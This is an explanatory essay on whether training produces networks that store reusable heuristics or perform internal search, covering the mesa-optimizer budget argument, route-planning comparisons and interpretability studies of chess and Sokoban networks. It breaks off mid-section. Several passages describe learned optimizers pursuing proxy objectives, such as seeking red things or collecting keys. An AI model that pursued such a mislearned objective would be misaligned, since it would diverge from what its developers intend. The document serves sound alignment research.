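# Can libraries of reusable heuristics keep pace with growing task diversity?

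## Stored heuristics, reusable skills and search

A neural network that has learned many tasks can apply whichever response fits from a stock of learned ones, or work out an answer on the spot by comparing possibilities. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend, have long asked which method networks tend to learn through training. According to a well-known argument, more varied tasks push training towards working answers out, because learning a separate response for every task becomes impractical. The counterargument is that tasks can share responses, so a modest stock may be enough for many tasks.

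### What training produces

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeating a few steps many times. The network processes an example, and a score called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is the trained model.

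The loss usually depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same answers by quite different internal methods have the same loss. Developers therefore do not choose the method, and researchers who want to know it have to look inside the network after training.

A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps a recognised kind of situation to a response without comparing alternatives. "If the opponent has two in a row and the third square is free, block it" is a heuristic for tic-tac-toe, where following simple rules is enough for perfect play. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced language models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to particular patterns of numbers and promote particular answers. A *skill* is a heuristic or a longer routine that can serve more than one task. A *library* is all the skills that a trained model has stored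 in its parameters or an AI agent has stored in files.

*Search* is a run-time process that takes a goal, considers or constructs candidate solutions, and returns one that scores well. A standard example is a chess program that plays out thousands of continuations before it moves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the name *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself performs search toward some objective. The paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because gradient descent is already an optimizer and the model it produces would be a second one underneath. A system can produce good results without search. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any optimization.

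Alignment researchers care whether training produces a model that searches, because such a model has an objective, and that objective may differ from the intended one even if the two agree on every training example. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained only in mazes with red doors. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior would look the same either way until it was put in a maze with blue doors.

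### Three costs

Stored responses and search differ in how much training effort, stored parameters and run-time compute they use. Training effort is the data and computation that gradient descent uses before the model performs well. Stored parameters are the share of the network that a method occupies. Run-time compute is the computation that the trained model uses on each task instance.

Heuristics are quick to run, but training has to instil each one and the network has to store it. A search procedure can be compact and still cover a huge range of cases, but it takes more computation per case. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to favour precomputed heuristics, and a penalty on the length of the model's description to favour search. In practice, neither penalty need dominate. The 2022 forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out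 that a network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of working memory, and that whatever it uses to evaluate candidates is unavailable for producing a better direct response.

### Routes among 1,000 towns

For example, suppose a system must give driving directions from any of 1,000 towns to any other. Since the trip from A to B and the trip back count separately, there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 tasks.

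The crudest solution is a complete table that stores one route for each trip. Each request takes a single look-up, and every stored route can be the best one. But the table has 999,000 entries, and learning one doesn't help with learning the others.

A library needs fewer entries than the table if trips share stored routes. Suppose 30 of the towns serve as hubs and each of the other 970 is assigned to a hub nearby. The library stores a route from each of those towns to its hub and another one back, which takes 2 × 970 = 1,940 entries, and a route for every ordered pair of hubs, which takes 30 × 29 = 870 more. The total is 2,810, roughly a 355th of the table. To answer a request, the system joins at most three entries, going from town to hub, hub to hub, and hub to town. Some trips are longer than necessary, because the library sends the driver through a hub even when two neighbouring towns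 have a direct road between them.

A search program consists of a little code and a map of perhaps 3,000 road links, counting each direction of travel separately. It stores no routes. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, begins at the starting town and repeatedly extends the shortest partial route found so far until it reaches the destination. This finds the best route on the map, but it may have to examine several hundred towns, and the program reuses nothing from earlier searches.

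A table that stores a separate rule for every task does worse than both a library of reusable skills and search, so the useful comparison is between the library and search. Arguments that search outperforms such a table don't count against the library.

Search depends on its map as much as on its code. Adding one town adds 2,000 entries to the table, two to the library, and about three links to the map. The search code stays the same size as the world expands, but the map grows, and in this example it holds slightly more items than the library. The comparison is rough, since a library entry describes a whole leg of a journey and a map entry only one stretch of road. Thirty hubs would also be too few to serve a much larger country well. If the number of hubs rises with the square root of the number of towns, the library stays near three entries per town and so grows about as fast as the map.

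The example makes both the library and search look somewhat better than they are. Every trip in the library follows the same three-part pattern, so working out which entries to combine takes almost no effort, and few other collections of tasks are this regular. As for search, a programmer can write down Dijkstra's algorithm directly, whereas gradient descent would have to find a search procedure through small adjustments to parameters.

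Engineers have built the search program and the hub library at continental scale, where the complete table is impractical. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares all three on the road network of Western Europe, which has 18 million junctions and 42.5 million one-way links. In this comparison, preparation time corresponds to training effort, storage to parameters, and query time to run-time compute.

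| Method | Storage | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search (Dijkstra) | 0.4 GiB | none | 2.2 seconds |
| Search with stored shortcuts | 0.4 GiB | 5 minutes | 110 microseconds |
| Hub library with search as a fallback | 2.5 GiB | 22 minutes | 2.1 microseconds |
| Complete table | 1.2 million GiB | 145 hours | 0.06 microseconds |

The figures for the complete table are estimates, because it would need more than a petabyte of memory. Plain search visited 9.3 million junctions on an average query, about half of those on the continent. The hub library, a technique called transit node routing, answered about a million times faster than plain search and used six times the storage. It also avoids the detours of the toy version, because each place has several hubs and the system compares the combinations. For short trips that may bypass the hubs altogether, it uses search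 instead.

### When a road closes

The methods also differ in how easily they can be updated when a road closes. Deleting one link from the map is enough for the search program to return a correct route on the next request.

In the library, each hub stands for about 33 towns, including itself, so a single hub-to-hub entry serves about 1,100 trips (33 × 33). If the closure breaks that entry, all 1,100 trips fail. One corrected entry fixes them all, while the table needs a separate correction for every trip whose stored route used the road. Neither the table nor the library contains a way to work out the new route, so someone with a map has to do that and write in the new entry.

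Real routing systems make this repair fast by separating what changes often from what rarely changes. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes about six minutes to work out where shortcuts should go on a European road network, based only on how the roads connect. When travel times change, the method keeps the shortcuts in place and recomputes only their lengths, which takes about ten seconds on one processor thread or a little over one second on sixteen. It can treat a closure as an infinite travel time. Reuse saves less when travel times change across the whole network. *First Passage Percolation with Queried Hints* (2024) notes that traffic generally shifts in this way, and that a leading method of this type must then rebuild almost all its shortcuts.

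A trained network is harder to correct than any of these programs, because its routes are stored in its parameters and changing them takes more training. The same is true of a model that searches a map stored in its parameters. But if the request mentions the closure, a model with a general search procedure can exclude the closed road immediately, while a model made of heuristics would need to have learned how to respond to closures.

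Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a related test on real networks. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model of 89 million parameters learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, while Manhattan has about 21 million ordered pairs of intersections. On pairs absent from the training data, 97% of the model's routes were the shortest, so it was doing more than looking up memorized routes. When the researchers replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes dropped from 99% to 69%.

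The disturbance had only moved the car off its expected path, without closing any streets, so a search program with the right map would have started again from the car's new position. A second model, trained on random wanderings through the city, held at 99% under the same disturbance. It was larger, at 1.5 billion parameters, but another model of that size, trained on near-shortest routes, also broke down. The difference apparently came from what the model learned from wandering routes, not from its size.

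Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the model trained on wandering routes had an incoherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's internals and found a highly faithful map. The network represents the intersections and the streets between them, keeps a running estimate of its position, and tracks the direction of the destination with a signal they call a goal compass. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant destinations. The model's errors came mostly from losing track of its position on a good map. The model is hard to classify as using either heuristics or search. It stores a map, as a search program does, but the mechanisms they found choose the next turn by a rule of thumb, favoring a street that exists and leads roughly the right way.

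### Between heuristics and search

Mixed cases like this are common, and route planning shows why. A\* search, which Bast and colleagues also describe, is Dijkstra's algorithm with an added estimate of the remaining distance. Better stored knowledge improves the estimate and gradually reduces the search needed. If the estimate is always zero, A\* spreads out in every direction, as Dijkstra's algorithm does. If the estimate is perfect, A\* visits only places on the shortest routes, leaving almost nothing to compare.

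Writers disagree about how broadly to apply the word "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, with A\* near one end of the spectrum and a thermostat at the other. A commenter objects that good problem-solvers enumerate very little, and that what matters is having a general method that can take any objective from a broad class and return something that scores well on it. The author replies that this would include methods that calculate the answer directly, without comparing alternatives. *Searching for Search*, another forum post, argues that researchers do not yet know what search is.

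Stored heuristics and search are also unlikely to be neatly separated inside a network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against looking for a distinct optimizer module, and evidence from language models is consistent with this. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice of "a" or "an" depends on a later word. The 14-billion-parameter model had internal features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an", and disabling such features harmed its performance. Smaller models had the beginnings of the same mechanism. On rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

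Chess engines combine stored heuristics with search. In Leela Chess Zero, a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses those judgements to decide which continuations to examine. Training also teaches the network to predict which moves the search will favour, which turns the results of search into stored heuristics.

Earlier work had found that the network also looks ahead without tree search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move appeared in the network's middle layers but not in its final output. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers had learned to prefer safe play and replaced the winning move, often a sacrifice, with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the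 puzzles.

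## The case that more tasks favour search

The best-known argument that varied training favours search comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who assume that training can do only a limited amount of selection among possible policies (rules for what to do in each situation). They hypothesise that good performance in any environment requires some minimum amount of this selection. Training can do it in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained model can do it at run time by searching. They argue that run-time selection becomes the better option as tasks multiply.

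### Dividing a fixed budget

The paper measures selection in bits of *optimization power*. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so 10 bits are enough to single out one policy among 1,024. The model has four quantities:

- N is the number of task instances, each of which calls for different behavior.
- P is the optimization power that training applies in total. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
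- x is the optimization power that the trained model applies by searching, each time it meets an instance.
- f(x) is the share of P that training must spend to produce a model capable of x bits of search.

Whatever training doesn't spend on the search procedure goes into heuristics, and these have to cover all N instances. Each instance therefore gets (P − f(x))/N bits of tuning. Search does not thin out in this way, because the model applies all x bits to whichever instance comes up. The total for each instance is

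(P − f(x))/N + x

and the paper assumes that training settles on x\*, the value of x that makes this total largest, with f(x) never exceeding P.

Adding one more bit of search gives every instance one bit and takes f′(x) bits from training. The N instances share that loss, so each gives up f′(x)/N bits of tuning, and more search is worthwhile as long as f′(x)/N is below 1. With 50 instances, for example, it is worth giving up as many as 50 bits of training for one more bit of search. If each further bit of search takes more from training than the last, the best split is where f′(x) = N, unless the budget runs out first.

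Nobody knows what f looks like for a real network. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, then f′(x) = 2x, so the best x is N/2 until x reaches 100, where search uses the whole budget.

| Instances (N) | Search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

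With ten instances, heuristics account for nearly all of the total, and search improves it by a quarter of one percent. With 100, a quarter of the training budget goes into search. From 200 on, the whole budget goes into search, and the total stays at 100 bits however large N becomes, while the total from heuristics alone would fall towards zero.

A larger training budget delays the switch to search. With this f, the switch happens at N = 2√P, so a hundred times more training raises the threshold from 200 instances to 2,000. If the variety of the training data grew in proportion to the amount of training, N would still eventually exceed the threshold.

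Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution. Evolution has to spread its selection over a vast range of circumstances, so the policies it can tune directly, such as those of plants, stay simple. Animals with nervous systems can do some of the selecting themselves. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but the argument leads them to suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many narrow AI services instead of one general system.

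### How the answer depends on f

The table shows a smooth shift from heuristics to search because of the choice of f. According to the paper, much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Suppose, then, that any search at all takes a fixed 2,500 bits on top of x². Below 100 instances, the best policy contains no search, and just above 100 the best x jumps from zero to 50. The formula only identifies the best split. To reach that split, gradient descent also needs a path on which nearly every step helps.

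Run-time compute also limits how much a model can search. A model that blindly lists candidates must examine about a million to apply 20 bits, and about a quadrillion to apply 50. Suppose the network can manage only 20 bits. That takes 400 bits of training, so the other 9,600 go into heuristics no matter how diverse the tasks are. With 1,000 instances, each gets 20 bits from search and 9.6 from tuning, nearly three times what heuristics alone would give. Such a model would be hard to classify as mainly search or mainly heuristics, because search supplies most of the bits on each instance while heuristics take up almost all of the training.

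### Two assumptions

The paper explicitly assumes that each instance needs "a completely distinct policy". Dividing by N is correct only if tuning for one instance is useless for all the others, as in the complete table of routes between 1,000 towns. If instances share skills, the tuning is split fewer than N ways and search loses some or all of its advantage. The formula also maximises the minimum performance, so it gives a rare instance the same weight as a common one.

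N is hard to define, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. It is unclear whether N is larger in an environment that always has the same broad features but random details, or in one that has two sharply different kinds of instance, each broadly uniform. The paper suggests fixing every level of description but one and varying diversity at that level. This works for a thought experiment, but on real training data, deciding what counts as a separate instance already settles much of the dispute about sharing.

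The model also assumes that f(x) hardly depends on N. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues justify this on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs, though they concede that f(x) will still depend on N to some extent. They also published the argument as a forum post, where a commenter objected in 2019 that f does vary with the environment.

The amount a network must learn in order to search may also grow with the number of tasks. In the route-planning example the map grows, and a network that searches needs its own equivalent of that map. Suppose that this knowledge takes 10 bits of training per instance, with the other numbers as in the table. At 200 instances, the map takes 2,000 bits and leaves enough for 89 bits of search. At 900 instances, it leaves enough for about 32. At 1,000, the map uses up the budget and the model cannot search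 at all, so greater diversity has reduced search as well as heuristics. The assumption that search needs no extra training as tasks multiply is safest where the input describes the world, as with a drawn maze, or where the rules stay fixed while the positions vary, as in chess.

### Compression

Training could favour search even without a budget or a large N, because training methods generally favour simpler models and a search procedure can be a very short description of a very long policy. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that must get through a single long maze. A path with 100,000 left-or-right turns takes 100,000 bits to write down, while a 500-character program that solves any maze takes about 4,000. If the preference for short descriptions were strong enough, training on one maze could therefore produce a model that solves them all.

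The saving depends on structure that the instances have in common. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but all three can be played well with a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics. A classifier trained on random noise has no shared structure to compress. In the maze case, the search program is short if the network sees the maze in its input. If the network has to remember the maze, its parameters must also store the layout, which removes some of the saving.

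In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the forum writer johnswentworth (2022) gives a reason to expect training to favour compact methods. A method that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so many settings of the network implement it, and training is more likely to land on one of them. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough for this to matter.

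Even if it does, compression is a better argument against the complete table than against the library. According to johnswentworth, compactness favours fewer, more general pieces over many specialised ones. Both a search procedure and a skill that serves a thousand tasks fit that description.

### Searching with heuristics

Generating complete plans and then discarding the bad ones would be hopeless for most real problems. johnswentworth calls this method "babble and prune" and thinks that people who doubt learned search often have it in mind. People planning a trip to the grocery store start with the tightest constraint instead. If their calendar is nearly full, they look for a free hour first and choose the store later, since there is probably one nearby wherever they are. The constraint rules out most plans, so they don't have to consider each one.

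Search needs heuristics to be efficient, but if every new goal required new ones, it would need a library as large as the one it was supposed to replace. He answers that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check the calendar first when planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting. Similarly, on a road map, two coordinates for each of the 1,000 towns (2,000 numbers in all) are enough to calculate the straight-line distance for all 999,000 trips, and A\* can use that distance as its estimate whatever the destination.

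He also describes a general way to produce such heuristics, called problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. If a maze had no walls, the shortest path would be a straight line to the exit, so a search of the real maze can first try the openings with the shortest straight-line distance to the exit. A model that could relax problems would not have to learn a separate heuristic for each environment.

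His other argument is that subproblems favour a general procedure over one with a single built-in goal. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search program works out how to reach Sacramento or San Francisco, which is another route-finding problem. A procedure that accepts any start and destination can call itself on each part, at every level of the plan.

Vendrov found much of this persuasive. In a comment on the post, he calls general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for expecting inner search that resembles A\*, and says he has added it to the caveats in his own post. But he thinks recursion helps only in recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. A standard transformer passes its input through each layer once, so it would need another copy of the procedure for each level of recursion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps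 before they answer, partly avoid this limit because each step becomes input for the next. Sandmann and colleagues describe such a model as guiding a search over possible chains of thought.

In this account, much of search's efficiency comes from stored knowledge. The post also recommends caching the solutions to common subproblems so that the search doesn't have to find them again, and a large enough collection of cached solutions is itself a library.

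### Situations never met before

Thane Ruthenis, in another comment on the post, adds that agents in the real world often face situations unlike any that have come up before, so they cannot have memorised a good response. If failure is fatal, they need generality to survive. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose under an extreme form of this pressure, in which whole environments were new, and notes that developers already avoid repeating training examples. johnswentworth agreed that his post had missed this point.

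A parent in the 2019 discussion gives a small-scale example. Their child starts a new logic game with a lot of trial and error, backtracking from dead ends. With practice, she recognises solutions earlier, sometimes at first sight. When the levels get harder or change in kind, her intuitions stop working and she goes back to trial and error. She relies on search until she learns new heuristics, so how often she needs it depends on how often the game changes in ways her existing heuristics can't handle.

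A new case favours search when existing skills, alone or combined, do not fit it. The number of unseen examples doesn't measure this, because existing skills can handle some new cases. The Manhattan navigation model handled nearly all unseen trips, for example, and a closely related model chose its turns by a rule of thumb.

Varied training data could also lead a model to learn search by predicting people. Hubinger and colleagues point out that humans often act as optimizers, so a model that predicts what people do may have to represent how they weigh options. The model could then use the same machinery for its own decisions. This would apply especially to language models, since people wrote most of the text they learn from, but it is a conjecture about what predicting people requires.

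### A game built on a hash function

The commenter who questioned f in 2019 also claimed, more boldly, that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another participant replied with a game designed to make heuristics useless. It uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits with no visible relation to it. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds the letter A or B to the end, and the hash of the result replaces the string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the string's first bit is 1.

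A table can play the game perfectly when it starts from an empty string, because there are only 1,023 positions in which someone has to move. The participant also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string. A 256-bit starting string has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for a table. A rule that picks letters without computing the hash should win half the time. Search almost always wins, because each of the 1,024 possible sequences of letters has an even chance of ending in a 1, and trying them in turn takes two attempts on average.

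The commenter agreed that the claim failed for at least some such tasks, but said it had covered only "realistic" ones, a word the commenter could not yet define. The commenter later wondered whether a neural network might learn the one-player game, perhaps with some accuracy even without memorising it. That would be surprising, because the network would have to find a weakness in SHA-256 or learn to compute it, and computing it is most of what search requires.

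Few tasks outside cryptography hide every regularity so thoroughly. The game also gives little support to the idea that training produces search. Search is the only good method here, but training would probably fail to find it, because a network must calculate the hash exactly to look ahead. An almost correct version of SHA-256 predicts winners no better than chance, so gradient descent would have no signal from partial progress.

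### What search needs to know

The same commenter argued that search generalises well only when a system can accurately determine its options, what would follow from each, and how good those outcomes would be. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, had a large advantage because its developers gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves without error. A network that searches internally has to learn its own version of the rules and its own estimates of value, and it's doubtful that it would learn both well enough.

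Video games seem to support this. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2 and AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft, both arguably more varied games than chess, and neither system used AlphaZero's tree search. Most of the optimization happened during training. The commenter allowed that the networks might have been searching internally without anyone being able to tell.

An accurate simulator may not be enough either. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, finds that search can make an agent worse even when its predictions are highly accurate, because of errors in its estimates of each action's value. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the estimates contain random errors. The action with the highest estimate will look about two and a half standard deviations better than it is, and this overestimate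 grows as more actions are compared. Search also considers actions that were rare or absent in training, where errors are likely to be larger. In the paper, training several value functions and using the lowest estimate reduces the problem.

This weakens the claim that search can handle new situations immediately. In the budget model, x bits of search are always worth x bits of tuning, but in practice this holds only if the model used in the search has knowledge that extends to the new situation. The part of the budget used to acquire that knowledge is included in f.

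The commenter expected AlphaZero to still play chess very well without its tree search, and to keep improving if its network grew. Someone estimated in reply that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, well short of superhuman. They also suspected that the network already did some search internally, though nobody could check this in 2019.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

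Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have since found planning in networks for two games. These studies show that gradient descent can find something like search with a feasible amount of compute. None varied the number of tasks, so they don't test whether more tasks lead to more search-like computation.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero without the engine's tree search. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move after one pass through 15 layers. It plays well enough this way to earn a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a smaller version of it does not, because these were the most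 likely to require look-ahead.

Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered position into Leela's calculation for the original, which should damage Leela's answer if that square matters to the decision. In layer 10, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than one would expect if Leela considered only the present position. Replacing its numbers lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move would land, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

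They also found one route this information takes to the decision. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and one head in layer 12 often connects the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's landing square from Leela's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained copy of the network.

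Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this using 609 puzzles that offer an alternative line. Disturbing the squares that belong to one line often switched the network's move to the other, as would be expected if the network evaluates both. Cruz also found traces of the player's later moves up to the seventh, although the signal for the seventh was weak.

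The same study suggests that Leela doesn't have one general search routine. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters less in other patterns, and when all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. But the network seems to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways. Leela therefore appears to have a small collection of look-ahead skills, each reused at several depths.

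The puzzles from Sandmann and colleagues, where Leela's later layers replace the winning move, count against the argument from novelty. The researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these positions, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have taught Leela the right answer, but they most likely never came up. Search should be most valuable in such unusual positions, yet Leela's final choice in them followed a preference that suits ordinary games.

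### Planning in Sokoban

Leela's training favours look-ahead unusually strongly, because the network learns to predict the results of a tree search. Networks for the puzzle game Sokoban provide cleaner evidence. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner may make the level impossible. The networks were trained by model-free reinforcement learning, so they improved through reward alone, with no built-in simulator of the game. They are also recurrent, meaning that they carry their internal state from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had expected recurrence to make search easier to learn, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to compute.

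Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside one of these networks for concepts useful in planning. They found that it forms internal plans for pushing boxes to targets. They could steer its actions by altering these plans, so the plans helped determine what it did.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network represents a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance and influences them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a level. Through training, the network also learns to sometimes pace in circles at the start, which gives it more run-time compute before it commits to a push. The researchers also extended the network to levels much larger than any in its training, which is the kind of generalization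 that the case for search predicts.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism. The network has internal maps of the board, each standing for a direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. Small groups of parameters called kernels extend these paths one step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles put negative values on the map. When a path leads into a wall, the same kernels carry these values back along it, erasing its last few steps and letting another path emerge. This is a form of backtracking, and it is closer to textbook search than anything researchers have found in Leela.

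The kernels also help explain how the network could handle larger levels, since a convolutional network applies the same kernels at every square of the board. A single kernel is close to a heuristic, because it responds in a fixed way to a local pattern. The network searches by applying a few kernels repeatedly to whatever level it is playing.

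## The case that reusable skills keep pace

The Sokoban network uses the same small library of kernels on every level. The budget model of Hubinger and colleagues excludes such sharing because it assumes that each task instance needs a completely distinct policy. People who expect heuristics to keep pace with varied tasks reject that assumption. Some of them also argue that a network could make better use of the run-time compute that search takes.

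### The claim that heuristics are enough

A commenter claimed in 2019 that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The claim was about what gradient descent builds inside a network. Given a big enough network and enough training, perhaps with all the world's computing power at the time, the commenter expected a very large bundle of heuristics to play chess well. The commenter also expected that adding a small, hand-written tree search would still improve it, so the best program at any given level of compute would probably combine the two.

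One of the paper's authors thought it was a question of degree, with heuristics alone doing fairly well even in a diverse environment, some optimization doing better, and more doing better still. The commenter predicted that if a chess network was already doing something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would no longer do it, presumably because it would have room for heuristics that made the search unnecessary. Results from language models so far suggest the opposite, since Hanna and Ameisen found clearer signs of planning in larger Qwen-3 models than in smaller ones. But choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small planning problem, and the prediction was about networks with spare capacity.

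The commenter also expected trained systems to have broad abilities without dividing neatly into an objective and the machinery for pursuing it. People don't divide neatly this way either, since most are unsure what their ultimate goal is, and someone who wants a family may later find public service more fulfilling. Such a system could still go wrong in the way that worries alignment researchers. In a simple game with keys and chests, a small network that does no search can learn to head for the nearest key and then behave as if collecting keys were its objective.

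In the June 2019 *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah discussed Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. Selection evaluates candidates separately and picks one, while control steers towards a result without being able to try the alternatives, as a heat-seeking missile does. Shah thought that most of what people call intelligence is closer to control. He still thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would quite likely involve a learned optimizer. He reasoned that gradient descent is relatively weak and that AGI would have to be much more powerful.

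A related argument against separate rules for every task is that deep learning needs many examples. If a network had to learn every task from scratch, including how the world works, it could never reach human-level performance on all of them, so training would have to produce a system that does the remaining optimization itself. When tasks share knowledge of the world, gradient descent has to learn it only once.

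### A fixed amount of compute

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that the compression argument carries over human programmers' preference for short programs. Programmers prefer them because they are easy to write and check, and a programmer's time usually costs more than the machine's. With no limit on running time, the shortest program is usually some form of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. The program takes only a few lines, but a list of ten items has 3.6 million possible orders.

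Gradient descent works under different limits. Vendrov imagines a network that can perform at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and has 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes the parameters to give the best approximate answer within these limits. Short methods have little or no advantage, and leaving compute unused saves nothing. Search is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the answer more than a better direct policy would with the same steps.

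Suppose the network splits its compute evenly among the candidates it compares. Comparing 128 candidates gives at most seven bits of selection and leaves less than 1% of the compute for judging each one. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates and halves the compute for each, so search stops helping once poorer judgement loses more than the extra bit gains. Methods that share work between candidates or rule out many at once do better, but they rely on regularities in the task, and a direct policy may be able to use the same regularities.

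Vendrov thinks AlphaStar very likely chose its moves in StarCraft without evaluating many possibilities. He also doubts that search sets humans apart from other species. He finds it much more plausible that people succeed because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale. Culture would then be something like a shared library, although somebody had to discover each item before others could copy it. The person he was answering agreed that culture matters but thought search obviously does too.

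Vendrov allows several exceptions. In domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, there may be no shortcut that works better than trying paths. A preference for simple methods could then lead training to produce search. The Sokoban networks fit this exception fairly well, since every level is a new arrangement of walls and boxes. Vendrov's argument also allows for control, in which a network could compare the current state with a desired one and act on the difference, as a thermostat does.

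Human evolution is the usual example of an optimizer that produced another optimizer, but Vendrov thinks it favoured compact methods because of a constraint that gradient descent lacks. A genome is too short to specify each connection in the brain, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Future training methods could have a similar constraint, for instance if many separate machines had to exchange updates over slow links.

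Vendrov accepted johnswentworth's argument about problem relaxation but rejected the argument from compactness. If training strongly favoured policies with few parameters, he reasoned, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2022 he put the practical limit at a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied that leaving half the directions in parameter space free would already be a lot, and that free directions need not correspond to individual parameters that someone could delete. If Vendrov's estimate was about right, most of GPT-3's parameters stored something it used. That is consistent with either a large library or a search procedure with a large map.

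### Dividing by skills instead of tasks

Reuse also changes the training side of the comparison, and a small amendment to the budget model shows by how much. The amendment does not come from Hubinger and colleagues, but it keeps their notation. They divide the tuning by N, the number of task instances. If those instances draw on a common stock of skills, training only has to tune each skill once, so the divisor should be K(N), the number of distinct skills needed to cover N tasks. The total becomes

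(P − f(x))/K(N) + x

and the best split, as long as the budget allows it, is where f′(x) = K(N) instead of f′(x) = N. The pull towards search then depends on the number of distinct skills. More tasks strengthen it only if they require more skills.

Suppose every task is a sequence of T skills and any skill can fill any place in the sequence. K skills then cover K^T tasks, so N tasks need only K = N^(1/T) skills. The table applies this to 10,000 tasks, with the same budget (P = 10,000) and search effort (f(x) = x²) as before.

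| Skills per task (T) | Distinct skills (K) | Search (x) | Tuning per skill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |

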